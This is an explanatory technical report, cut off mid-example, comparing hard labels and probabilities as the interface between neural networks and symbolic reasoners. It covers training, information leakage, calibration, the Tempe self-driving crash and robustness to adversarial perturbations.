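# Hard labels or probabilities: what a neural network should pass to a symbolic reasoner, and the security consequences

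## What passes from a neural network to a symbolic reasoner?

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn to recognise patterns from examples, with symbolic programs, which derive conclusions from explicit rules. Usually, the network first turns raw data such as a camera image into concepts, such as a red light, a pedestrian or a handwritten 3. A symbolic reasoner, typically a logic program or a constraint solver, then derives an answer from those concepts, for instance that a car must stop. Engineers build systems this way because nobody can write traffic rules in terms of raw pixels, and because a network alone is not guaranteed to follow the rules.

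The interface is the point where the network's outputs become the reasoner's inputs, and a designer has to decide what to pass through it. One option is a hard label, the single most probable class without its probability. The other is a soft output, the vector of probabilities that the network assigns to all the classes. The choice can change the system's answer, and it changes how someone who tampers with the image can affect that answer.

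### Scores, probabilities and labels

A classifier network ends in a row of raw scores, one per class. These are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_M))

If three classes have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three scores does not change the probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter.

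Argmax returns the position of the largest entry, here the first class. It would return the same class for scores of 2, 1.99 and 0. For a yes-or-no concept, the network usually produces one score and one probability, and a threshold such as 0.5 replaces argmax. Some designs use thresholds that let several candidates through.

A driving example from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both options. The car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and may go otherwise. For one dashcam image, the network outputs a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian. With a threshold of 0.5, the reasoner receives the labels "red light, no pedestrian" and concludes "stop". If it receives the probabilities instead, and treats the two concepts as independent, it calculates a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 that neither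 is present, and therefore a probability of 0.92 for "stop".

### A network, a grounding function and a program

*Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (Bembenek and Murray, 2024) describes a system that combines a neural network with a symbolic reasoner as three functions. The network f maps a raw input x to a list of real-valued scores. The grounding function g converts the scores into a string of bits, which the symbolic program p can read. The program then computes the answer from the bits, so the system's output is p(g(f(x))).

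The function g determines whether the program p receives a hard label or probabilities. It can return bits that identify one class or, if p is a probabilistic program, bits that encode the probabilities as floating-point numbers. The network's weights can be identical in both cases, but p must be able to work with whatever g returns.

The standard test problem in this field is adding two handwritten digits from a pair of images, usually taken from the public MNIST collection. During training, the system receives the correct sum for each pair but not the individual digits. Bembenek and Murray write the hard-label version in Datalog, a simple rule language. Their program has twenty possible input facts ("the first digit is 0", and so on up to "the second digit is 9"), nineteen possible sums from 0 to 18, and one rule. The network produces twenty scores, g takes the argmax of the first ten and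 of the last ten, and the program adds the two resulting digits.

A system can output the correct sum even when it misclassifies the digits. For example, if it classifies a 3 and a 5 as two 4s, it still outputs 8. Researchers call this kind of systematic mistake a reasoning shortcut.

### The same sum, worked both ways

Suppose the network is unsure about both images. It gives the first image a probability of 0.55 of being a 3 and 0.45 of being a 5. It gives the second image 0.6 for a 6 and 0.4 for an 8. All other digits get probabilities small enough to ignore. (The numbers are invented.)

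With hard labels the reasoner receives a 3 and a 6, and the answer is 9.

With soft outputs it has four pairs to consider. Treating the two images as independent, it multiplies the digit probabilities within each pair:

- 3 and 6 make 9, with probability 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33
- 5 and 6 make 11, with probability 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27
- 3 and 8 make 11, with probability 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22
- 5 and 8 make 13, with probability 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18

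Two of the pairs add up to 11, so their probabilities are combined, giving the sums 9, 11 and 13 probabilities of 0.33, 0.49 and 0.18. The most probable sum is therefore 11, although the most probable pair of digits adds up to 9. Both calculations use the same network and the same arithmetic, and differ only in what the network passes to the reasoner.

The calculation for 11 is a small case of weighted model counting. Write "the sum is 11" as a logical formula over the digit facts. Any complete choice of digits that makes the formula true is a model of it. There are eight such pairs, from 2 and 9 to 9 and 2, of which only two carry noticeable probability here. The weight of a model is the product of the probabilities of its parts, and the weighted model count is the total over all models. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*,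 give the definition for yes-or-no variables:

WMC(φ) = the sum, over all models of φ, of ∏ p(v) for the variables that are true × ∏ (1 − p(v)) for those that are false

The driving rule fits this form. "Stop" has three models: a red light alone (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72), a pedestrian alone (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02) and both together (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18). Their probabilities add up to the 0.92 found above.

Listing the models one by one soon becomes impractical, since two digits allow 100 combinations and four allow 10,000. Weighted model counting is #P-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. The common remedy is knowledge compilation, in which software translates the formula into a circuit. The translation takes considerable computation but happens only once, and the circuit can then be evaluated quickly for every later input. In the circuit, AND becomes multiplication, OR becomes addition, and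 NOT becomes subtraction from one. Addition is correct because the compiler arranges the formula so that the branches under an OR exclude each other.

Manginas and colleagues compile a pair of driving rules in this way. A red light or a car in front requires braking, and the vehicle must either brake or accelerate, never both. The whole circuit amounts to one short expression:

p(brake) + p(accelerate) × (1 − p(red light)) × (1 − p(car in front))

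In the paper's example, the probabilities are 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front, so the rules hold with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724.

### Where existing systems stand

DeepProbLog works with the full distribution. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) extends ProbLog, a language in which facts carry probabilities, by letting a neural network supply some of those probabilities. In the paper's worked example, the question is whether the digits in two images, a 0 and a 1, add up to 1. The system first discards the rules and facts that are irrelevant to the question, which leaves only the digits 0 and 1. It then runs the network on both images. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1, and gives the second 0.2 and 0.6. Finally,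 the system turns the question into a formula, compiles the formula into a circuit and evaluates the circuit to get a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.5.

Scallop, a language from the University of Pennsylvania, reduces computation by keeping only the k most probable proofs of each candidate answer (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2021). A proof is a minimal set of input facts from which the answer follows, such as "the first digit is 5 and the second is 6". Whenever the program combines facts or merges alternative derivations, it ranks the proofs by probability and discards all but the top k. Weighted model counting then computes the answer's probability from the remaining proofs. The error in that probability is at most the total probability of the discarded proofs.

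In the invented example, k makes a visible difference:

| Sum | Hard labels | k = 1 | k = 2, or all proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | the answer | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 11 | – | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 13 | – | 0.18 | 0.18 |

With k = 1, the sum of the most probable pair gets the top score, so Scallop agrees with the hard-label system. Unlike that system, it still returns a score for every candidate. With k = 2, both pairs that add up to 11 count towards the score for 11, and the answer changes to 11.

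Keeping only the top k proofs can greatly reduce running time. For one question about a photograph, Huang and colleagues found that exact reasoning involved 2,619 proofs and took 14 minutes, while k = 3 left 39 proofs and took half a second. The effect on accuracy depends on the task. For sums of two digits, k = 1 reached 97.46%, about the same as DeepProbLog's 96.82%. For sums of four digits, where a single answer can have 670 proofs, k = 1 reached 47.11% and k = 3 reached 95.47%. Each system used the same k in training as in answering, so the low accuracy at k = 1 may come mostly from training.

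In some pipelines, the network passes only discrete facts to a separate solver. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, treats this as a recurring pattern in work from 2020 to mid-2026. A learned component produces an explicit structure, such as a database query, a plan or a list of the objects in a scene, and a parser or reasoner processes it. Such a pipeline can use any off-the-shelf solver because the solver doesn't need to handle probabilities.

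The position on this scale need not be fixed. *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023), the later paper on the full language, lists 18 built-in ways of running a program, of which four are discrete, six probabilistic and eight differentiable. The programmer can choose any of them without changing the rules.

### Why training favours soft outputs

Networks learn by gradient descent. Training measures the error of the final answer, computes how a tiny change in each weight would affect that error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. In a neuro-symbolic system, this calculation has to run backwards from the answer, through the program and the interface, into the network.

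Argmax blocks the gradient. A tiny increase in a losing score leaves the label unchanged, so the derivative is zero, except at an exact tie, where the label jumps and the derivative does not exist. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states more generally that argmax is piecewise constant and that its derivatives carry no information for learning. If the true sum in the example is 11, a hard-label system can detect that 9 is wrong but gets no information about which digit to change or in which direction.

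The soft version does give a hint. The probability of 11 is

P(11) = p₁(5) × p₂(6) + p₁(3) × p₂(8)

where p₁ and p₂ are the digit probabilities for the two images. Its derivative with respect to p₁(5) is p₂(6), or 0.6, and with respect to p₁(3) it is p₂(8), or 0.4. Both readings of the first image get some credit, and 5 gets more. Once the softmax has shared out the effect, the step raises the score for 5 and lowers the score for 3. DeepProbLog computes these derivatives on the same circuit that gives the answer, then passes them to the network for ordinary training.

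A network that makes hard choices can still learn, but it needs a substitute for the missing gradient. The most direct is the straight-through method, which uses argmax in the forward pass but deliberately treats it in the backward pass as if it had returned its input unchanged (*Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks*, 2023). Another option is to try every possible label and average the results, but *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) rules this out for all but the smallest problems, because each label needs its own forward and backward pass. Other methods use a solver to find digits that fit the known sum, then train the network on them as though they were the true labels.

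Bembenek and Murray compared two solver-based methods with soft training on digit addition, using 100 random starting networks for each. Soft training reached about 98% accuracy in 94 of the 100 runs. A solver that always chose the digits closest to the network's current predictions learned all ten digits correctly in only 25 runs, because it tended to keep its early guesses. A second solver, which began with fairly random choices and gradually relied more on the network's predictions, reached about 98% every time. In a different test, where both digits in every pair were the same, this second solver averaged 70% on the sums, while soft training stayed at 98%. Such a system can therefore be trained without soft outputs, but soft training was fairly reliable in both tests and took about half the time.

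The finished system does not have to use the same interface as training. Once training has set the weights inside f, an engineer can replace the softmax in g with an argmax and run the ordinary, non-probabilistic version of the rules. Soft training in Bembenek and Murray's framework works this way, with smoothed versions of g and p replacing the originals while the network learns. Logic Tensor Networks, a system that trains on degrees of truth between 0 and 1, also picks the most probable combination of concepts when it answers. Marconato and colleagues point out that the main designs all agree when the network puts all its probability on one combination. The switch therefore matters less when the trained network is more confident. On uncertain inputs like the two digits above, it can change the answer, so a security assessment has to examine the interface used at deployment as well as the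 one used in training.

### Who attacks, and with what

How much the interface matters for security depends on the attacker's access. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and rules and can compute gradients. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with this access, explicitly including access to the symbolic part. A label-only attacker can submit inputs but sees only the label returned, not the probabilities or the model's internals. A training-data poisoner alters some of the examples from which the network learns, usually to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch of pixels. Richards and colleagues also test this kind of attack.

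Attackers who work at deployment mostly use adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to the input chosen to cause an error. Researchers define "small" by setting a budget ε and allowing any altered input x′ whose distance from the original x is at most ε. They often measure this distance with the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. Richards and colleagues mostly use an L∞ budget of 0.03. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, this budget allows every pixel to become lighter or darker by up to 3% of the full range.

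Projected gradient descent is the standard way for a white-box attacker to search within the budget. It repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most increases the model's error. After each step, it projects the input back into the permitted region, which for the L∞ norm means trimming any pixel change that exceeds ε.

The derivative of argmax is zero almost everywhere, which hinders gradient-based attacks just as it hinders training. But an attacker who has the weights can easily avoid this problem by taking the gradient from the logits just before the argmax, or from a soft version of the whole system.

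## What does a hard label discard, and what else do probabilities carry?

Replacing a probability vector with its top class can lose information but never add any. This follows from a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. The theorem concerns mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another, on average:

I(T; P) = H(T) − H(T | P)

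Here T is the true class and P is the network's probability vector. H(T) is the entropy of T, meaning the uncertainty about it before anyone sees P, and H(T | P) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A yes-or-no question with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. If a label L depends on the image only through P, then

I(T; L) ≤ I(T; P)

The two sides of the inequality are equal only if P gives no further information about T once L is known. The inequality holds for every way of computing L from P, so no rule for picking the label can make it more informative about T than the vector.

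Suppose, as an invented example, that a traffic light is equally likely to be red or green, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. On half of the images, the network gives its top class a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. On the other half, it gives 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. Given the probability vector, the remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits in the first group and 0.97 bits in the second. The average is 0.72, so the vector supplies 0.28 bits. The labels alone are right 75% of the time, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so they supply only 0.19. Argmax discards about a third of the information because the reasoner can no longer tell the reliable labels from the doubtful ones.

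The inequality concerns what a reasoner could learn from its input, but it does not guarantee that a particular reasoner will use the probability vector well. This matters when an attacker chooses the image.

### A sum that corrects a digit

The lost information becomes useful when other evidence arrives. Suppose a reasoner must read two handwritten digits on a form where a clerk has also recorded their sum, 13. The network gives the first image a probability of 0.55 of being a 3 and 0.45 of being an 8. It gives the second a probability of 0.9 of being a 5 and 0.1 of being a 6.

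The hard labels, 3 and 5, add up to 8, which contradicts the recorded sum. So at least one label is wrong, or the clerk recorded the wrong sum.

With soft outputs, four pairs are possible:

- 3 and 5 make 8, with probability 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495
- 3 and 6 make 9, with probability 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055
- 8 and 5 make 13, with probability 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405
- 8 and 6 make 14, with probability 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045

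Only 8 and 5 fit the recorded sum, so the reasoner drops the other pairs and rescales the remaining probability to 0.405 / 0.405 = 1. (Real networks give every digit at least a tiny probability, so the result would be slightly below 1.) The digits are therefore 8 and 5, although the network gave 3 a higher probability than 8 for the first image.

A hard-label reasoner could reach the same answer here by assuming that only one label is wrong. No digit added to 3 makes 13, so the 3 has to change. If the recorded sum were 9, this assumption would not be enough, because changing either the 3 to a 4 or the 5 to a 6 would work. The probabilities would favor changing the 5 to a 6, because the network gave the 6 a probability of 0.1 and the 4 almost none.

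This correction works only if the recorded sum is right. If the digits are 3 and 5 but the clerk wrote 13 by mistake, the same arithmetic turns a correct 3 into an 8 with near certainty. The hard-label system would have stopped at a contradiction, and someone might then have checked the form.

### Older systems that faced the same choice

Radio engineers measured the loss from hard decisions long before anyone built neuro-symbolic systems. A satellite sends each bit as a pulse with one of two phases, and noise disturbs the pulse. The receiver turns each pulse into a number, which would be clearly positive or negative without noise. A hard-decision receiver keeps only the number's sign, while a soft-decision receiver also keeps a rough measure of its size. The soft-decision receiver can therefore treat a number just below zero as weak evidence and one far below zero as strong evidence.

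The transmitter adds redundancy with a code that permits only certain sequences of bits. The decoder then searches for the permitted sequence that best fits the readings. Like the recorded sum above, the code rules out most combinations and lets strong readings correct weak ones.

By 1971, engineers had established by theory and simulation that receivers lose about 2 decibels by making hard decisions, which means they need nearly 60% more signal energy to reach the same error rate. Recording each reading at eight levels, which takes three bits instead of one, gave most of the benefit of soft decisions. The loss compared with unlimited precision was then under a quarter of a decibel, or about 6% in energy.

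Programs that analyse text often work in stages. A parser determines the grammar of a sentence, for example, and a later stage uses the parse to work out who did what to whom. Each stage usually passes on only its best result, so an early mistake leads to errors in later stages. In *Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors*, Finkel, Manning and Ng (2006) instead drew random samples from each stage's distribution, ran the later stages on every sample and took the most common final answer. This improved results on both tasks they tried, labelling the roles of words in a sentence and judging whether one text implies another.

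When one analysis passes its best estimate to the next as if it were a known fact, the final result looks more certain than it is, as Lipman and Rodriguez explain in *On Data Analysis Pipelines and Modular Bayesian Modeling* (2024). Estimating everything in one joint model carries the uncertainty forward, but it also lets evidence flow backwards, so a badly specified part can distort the estimates of a sound one. Statisticians call this contamination, and the clerk's wrong sum is a small example. Lipman and Rodriguez examine a compromise called cut inference, in which the second stage receives the first stage's full distribution but cannot revise it. A cut version of the digit reader would still pass on 0.55 and 0.45, and the recorded sum would never turn the 3 into an 8. The reading is then protected from a wrong sum, but a correct sum can no longer fix a misread digit.

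### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car running software built by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the car. Nobody had attacked the system, but its label for the woman kept changing, and the software discarded information with each change.

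The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, and the usual goal of objects in that class. When the class changed, the software stopped using the history and treated the object as new. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal, predicted that they would stay where they were, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

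The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows the result:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
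| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The woman was walking steadily across the road the whole time. A record of her positions would have shown sideways movement, but no label lasted long enough for the software to build that record. Even while a label lasted, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally does. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

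A path predictor that received probabilities for all the classes would not have had to start again whenever the top class changed, but neither would one that received hard labels and kept each object's earlier positions. Uber changed its software to keep those positions after the crash. Probabilities would also not have supplied the missing rule for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Without that rule, the software would not have assigned the woman the goal of crossing the road even if it had labelled her correctly. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. That version also recognised her as a pedestrian, so the simulation cannot isolate the effect of keeping her earlier positions.

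The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their growing inattention as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the drug-impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Other design choices removed further protection. The software delayed braking for one second after detecting an emergency, and then did not brake hard if it could no longer avoid the collision. Uber had also switched off the car's factory emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

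### Probabilities that carry more than the concept

The extra information in a probability vector can also be about something other than the concept itself. Researchers discovered this in concept bottleneck models, in which one network predicts concepts such as "striped belly" or "pointed beak" and a second model uses only those concepts to predict the final answer, such as the species of bird. The second model is usually a learned classifier rather than a set of written rules. People like this design because they can inspect and correct the concepts, but that only works if each concept value means what its name suggests.

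Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested concepts that should have been useless. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit is odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data with every 4 and 5 removed. Both concepts were false for every image, so a classifier given their true values could only guess and would be right half the time. A classifier given the network's probabilities for the two concepts reached 69% accuracy.

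A concept probability reflects how far an image lies from the network's boundary between "4" and "not 4". An image that looks slightly like a 4 gets a slightly higher value than one that looks nothing like it, so the value also carries some information about the image's general shape. The main axis of variation in the images predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy by itself, and the "is a 4" value had a correlation of −0.72 with that axis. The network learned the two concepts first, without access to the odd-or-even task, so it wasn't trained to pass on this information.

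Researchers call this leakage. The term refers to information that passes from the first model to the second, and not to private data that reaches outsiders. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define its amount as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the final answer, ĉ the soft concepts and c the hard ones. It is the information about the answer that the soft concepts add for someone who already has the hard ones. The argmax loss in the traffic-light example, 0.28 − 0.19 = 0.09 bits, is the same kind of quantity, with the true concept in place of the final answer. To estimate it in practice, Ragkousis and Parbhoo first fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to the hard concepts. They then let the tree ask further questions about the probabilities, and measure how much the extra questions reduce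 the uncertainty about y. This also reveals which groups of examples depend on leakage.

A simpler experiment makes the mechanism visible. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, placed four clusters of points, or "blobs", on a plane:

| Centre of cluster | Concept | Target |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
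| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 |

The concept distinguishes the lower two clusters from the upper two. Each half contains one cluster of each target, so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the target. A network that learns the concept draws a line between the halves, and its probability depends on which side of the line a point is on and how far away it is. The four clusters therefore get very low, fairly low, fairly high and very high probabilities, from which a second classifier can predict the target. Its accuracy was 85.6% with soft concepts and 49.5% with hard concepts, which is no better than chance. For a target with two equally common values, 85.6% accuracy means that at least 0.4 bits leaked, out of a possible 1.

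This kind of leakage has a security consequence. In the blobs setting, someone who moves a point from the first cluster to the second changes the target from 0 to 1, while the concept label stays at 0. A person who checks only the concept labels would find nothing wrong.

### Leakage and honest doubt

The leakage formula counts every bit equally, including some that a designer wants. Lockhart and colleagues built another dataset in which all the points with target 0 come from overlapping clusters, so nobody could determine their concept. Uncertainty about a point's concept is therefore legitimate evidence that its target is 0. Soft concepts reached 99.7% on this dataset, compared with 51.9% for hard concepts.

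They also used Monte Carlo dropout to try to keep the information about doubt and remove the rest. This method runs the network many times on the same input, with randomly chosen neurons switched off each time. Each run produces a hard label, and the second classifier receives the average. A point well away from the boundary gets the same label in every run, however far away it is, so the average no longer reveals its distance. A doubtful point gets a mixture of labels, so the average still reflects the doubt.

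| Dataset | Soft | Hard | Average of hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept unrelated to the target | 85.6% | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Concept false for every point | 98.1% | 47.4% | 48.7% |
| Strong doubt signals the target | 99.7% | 51.9% | 95.2% |
| Slight doubt signals the target | 99.5% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| Odd or even digit, with the concept digits missing | 67.3% | 50.5% | 50.2% |

Averaging the labels over the runs removed the leakage in the first two rows and the last. It recovered nearly all of the useful doubt in the third row but little in the fourth, where the doubt was slight. Averaging the probabilities instead left most of the leakage, and accuracy on the first dataset was still 83.7%. All but one of these datasets are artificial and two-dimensional, so the results demonstrate the mechanism but provide little evidence about how much leaks in a large vision system.

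Training the two models together can make leakage worse, because it pushes the first network to encode whatever information the second one lacks. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent quantities and trained a model to predict whether at least two of them were positive, but gave it concepts for only two of the three. A classifier that used the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875 on AUC, a ranking measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained soft model scored 0.999. Each of its two concept values also predicted the missing third quantity, with an AUC of about 0.75.

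Leakage can occur even when the set of concepts is complete. In a test from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), the target was "concept 1 or concept 2", and leaked information still appeared as extra structure in the distribution of the learned concept values.

How far these findings apply to the systems in this report, where the second component is a symbolic program, depends on whether the program's rules are fixed or learned. A learned classifier can learn to use extra information in the difference between probabilities of 0.02 and 0.001, but a fixed rule such as addition uses each probability only as the weight of a digit. Systems that learn their rules, or the weights of their rules, are more exposed to this problem. Training the network by backpropagating through a fixed rule also rewards any concept values that give the right answer, whatever they mean, which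 is how reasoning shortcuts arise too.

### Hard concepts can leak too

Hard concepts can also leak information, although Lockhart and colleagues regard leakage as purely a symptom of soft concepts and say that thresholding prevents it completely. Mahinpei and colleagues had already found such leakage in meaningless hard concepts, which they defined by drawing random boundaries through the space of images and recording which side each image fell on. Even a modest number of these labels captured more about the images than one might expect. A single random boundary reveals little, but ten can divide the images into as many as 1,024 groups, and a classifier can learn the most common answer in each group. In *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) start from this problem and try to limit it by letting each class use only concepts relevant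 to it.

Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of leakage. Under Ragkousis and Parbhoo's formula, hard concepts cannot leak, because the formula counts only the information that soft concepts add to hard ones. If leakage means any information beyond the named concept, a hard label can carry some too. Hard labels do limit the total, since ten yes-or-no labels can carry at most ten bits. A designer who wants to limit leakage therefore has to control which concepts the network passes to the reasoner, as well as their format.

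Some researchers think efforts to prevent leakage have gone too far. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for "scales" must either get the missing information some other way or make mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds properly when a person corrects its concepts. Training can encourage this by penalising errors the model makes when all its concepts are set to their true values. The argument is persuasive for accuracy and for correction by hand, but less so for security, because the leaked information has no name and no rule constrains it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may help a model to learn spurious patterns, but treats that as a general weakness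 of neural networks and does not try to rebut it.

### When a probability can be trusted

A soft reasoner multiplies and adds the network's probabilities as though they were real frequencies. They match real frequencies only if the network is well calibrated, which means, for example, that about 80% of the predictions it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. Deep networks tend to be overconfident, giving their predictions higher probabilities than their accuracy justifies.

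The usual remedies adjust the scores after training. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before the softmax. With a temperature of 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities change from 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits a set of examples with known answers. For yes-or-no concepts, Platt scaling similarly adjusts the score by multiplying it by one number and adding another. Ragkousis and Parbhoo apply both methods before they build their trees, because a question such as "is the probability above 0.7?" makes little sense to a person if an output of 0.7 doesn't mean a 70% chance.

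Temperature scaling never changes which class comes first, so it doesn't affect the answers of a system that passes argmax labels, but it can change them in a system that passes probabilities. In the earlier example of two uncertain digits, the most probable sum was 11, with 0.49 against 0.33 for 9. If the network had been overconfident, with all its scores three times as large, its probabilities for the top digits would have been 0.65 and 0.77 instead of 0.55 and 0.6. The sum 9 would then have had a probability of 0.50 and the sum 11 only 0.42, so the answer would have changed. Because the answers of a system that passes probabilities depend on their scale, someone has to maintain that scale.

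Even good calibration is only an average over the kind of inputs on which engineers measured it. If a network is right on 99% of the ordinary images to which it gives a probability of 0.99, we still can't infer its accuracy on images altered to fool it. The probability vector is a fixed function of the image, so a white-box attacker can push it towards a chosen confidence as easily as towards a chosen label. Within the pixel budget, the attacker may therefore be able to choose the probability that the reasoner receives. Standard attacks often manipulate confidence already, because they drive the probability of the true class towards zero.

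The satellite receivers' decoders tolerated errors of 20% in the scale of the readings with no significant loss. That result depends heavily on the source of the noise, which was random and independent from one pulse to the next, while an attacker's changes are neither random nor independent.

False confidence does the most damage when a reasoner combines several sources. Suppose three cameras view a red traffic light. Two give red a probability of 0.8, but an attacker has altered the view of the third, which gives red only 0.001. With hard labels and a majority vote, red wins by two to one and the car stops. A soft reasoner that treats the cameras as independent, and red and green as equally likely beforehand, multiplies their odds for red: 4 × 4 × 1/999, or about 0.016. The resulting probability of red is under 2%, so the car drives on. That conclusion would be right if the third camera's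 view were untampered and its probabilities were accurate on such images. Multiplying the odds lets the attacked camera outweigh the other two, which a majority vote prevents by counting each camera equally.

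## How does a small change in the input move the reasoner's answer?

An attacker's change to an image has the same effect on the network's scores in both designs, because the network computes those scores before the interface converts them into a hard label or a soft output. A hard label stays the same until a different score becomes the highest, and then it switches completely, while a soft output passes every change in the scores to the reasoner. The reasoner's rule determines which design gives the steadier answer.

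### A label holds, then jumps

Suppose a network classifying an image of a traffic light gives red a score of 2, amber 1 and green 0. The margin between red and amber is 1. Suppose also that no score changes by more than 10 times the largest change to any pixel. The number 10 is then a Lipschitz constant of the network, written L.

If no pixel changes by more than ε, red can fall by at most 10ε and amber can rise by at most 10ε, so the margin shrinks by at most 20ε. Red stays on top as long as ε is below 1/20, or 0.05, so an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.03 cannot change this label.

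Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the general rule:

guaranteed safe change = margin / (L × 2^(1/q))

The value of q depends on how we measure the size of a change. If we measure it by the largest change to any pixel, q is 1, which gives the factor of 2 above. If we use straight-line distance, q is 2, which gives √2. The guarantee covers only stability, so if the network has mistaken an amber light for a red one by a wide margin, the label stays wrong throughout the safe region.

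The label can change abruptly at the edge of that region. If red scores 1.001 and amber 1, a shift of just over 0.001 turns the label from red to amber, and a much smaller shift would do the same at a closer tie. No constant can limit the ratio of the change in the label to the change in the image. So, as Brau and colleagues point out, a classifier's labels cannot have a Lipschitz constant, though its scores can, unless it gives every input the same label.

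### A probability moves at once

Softmax does have such a limit. Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that if no score changes by more than d, no probability changes by more than d/2. Nair also shows that d/2 is the smallest limit that always holds. Many earlier papers had assumed a limit of d. In the traffic-light example, a pixel budget of 0.03 moves each score by at most 0.3, so each probability moves by at most 0.15.

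For a yes-or-no concept with score s, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0:

| Score | Hard label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | 0.731 |
| 0.1 | present | 0.525 |
| −0.1 | absent | 0.475 |
| −1 | absent | 0.269 |

Between the first and second rows, the probability falls by 0.21 and the label does not change. Between the second and third rows, the probability falls by only 0.05, but the label reverses.

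The softmax temperature controls how steep this curve is. At temperature T, Nair's limit becomes d/(2T). As T falls, the curve approaches the sudden step of argmax. An overconfident network's scores are too large, which has the same effect as a low T, so the network behaves a little like a hard-label one.

### The jump returns at the final decision

A car has to brake or keep going, so a soft system must eventually turn its probabilities into a choice. It might brake when the probability of danger exceeds 0.5. That threshold is as abrupt as argmax, but it comes after the reasoning instead of before.

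In *On the Robustness of Most Probable Explanations* (2006), Chan and Darwiche analyse this kind of jump in Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables, each with a table that gives the probability of its values given the values of the variables that directly influence it. In one of their examples, A is true with probability 0.5. If A is true, B is false with probability 0.8. If A is false, B is true with probability 0.6. The most probable combination is "A true, B false", with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

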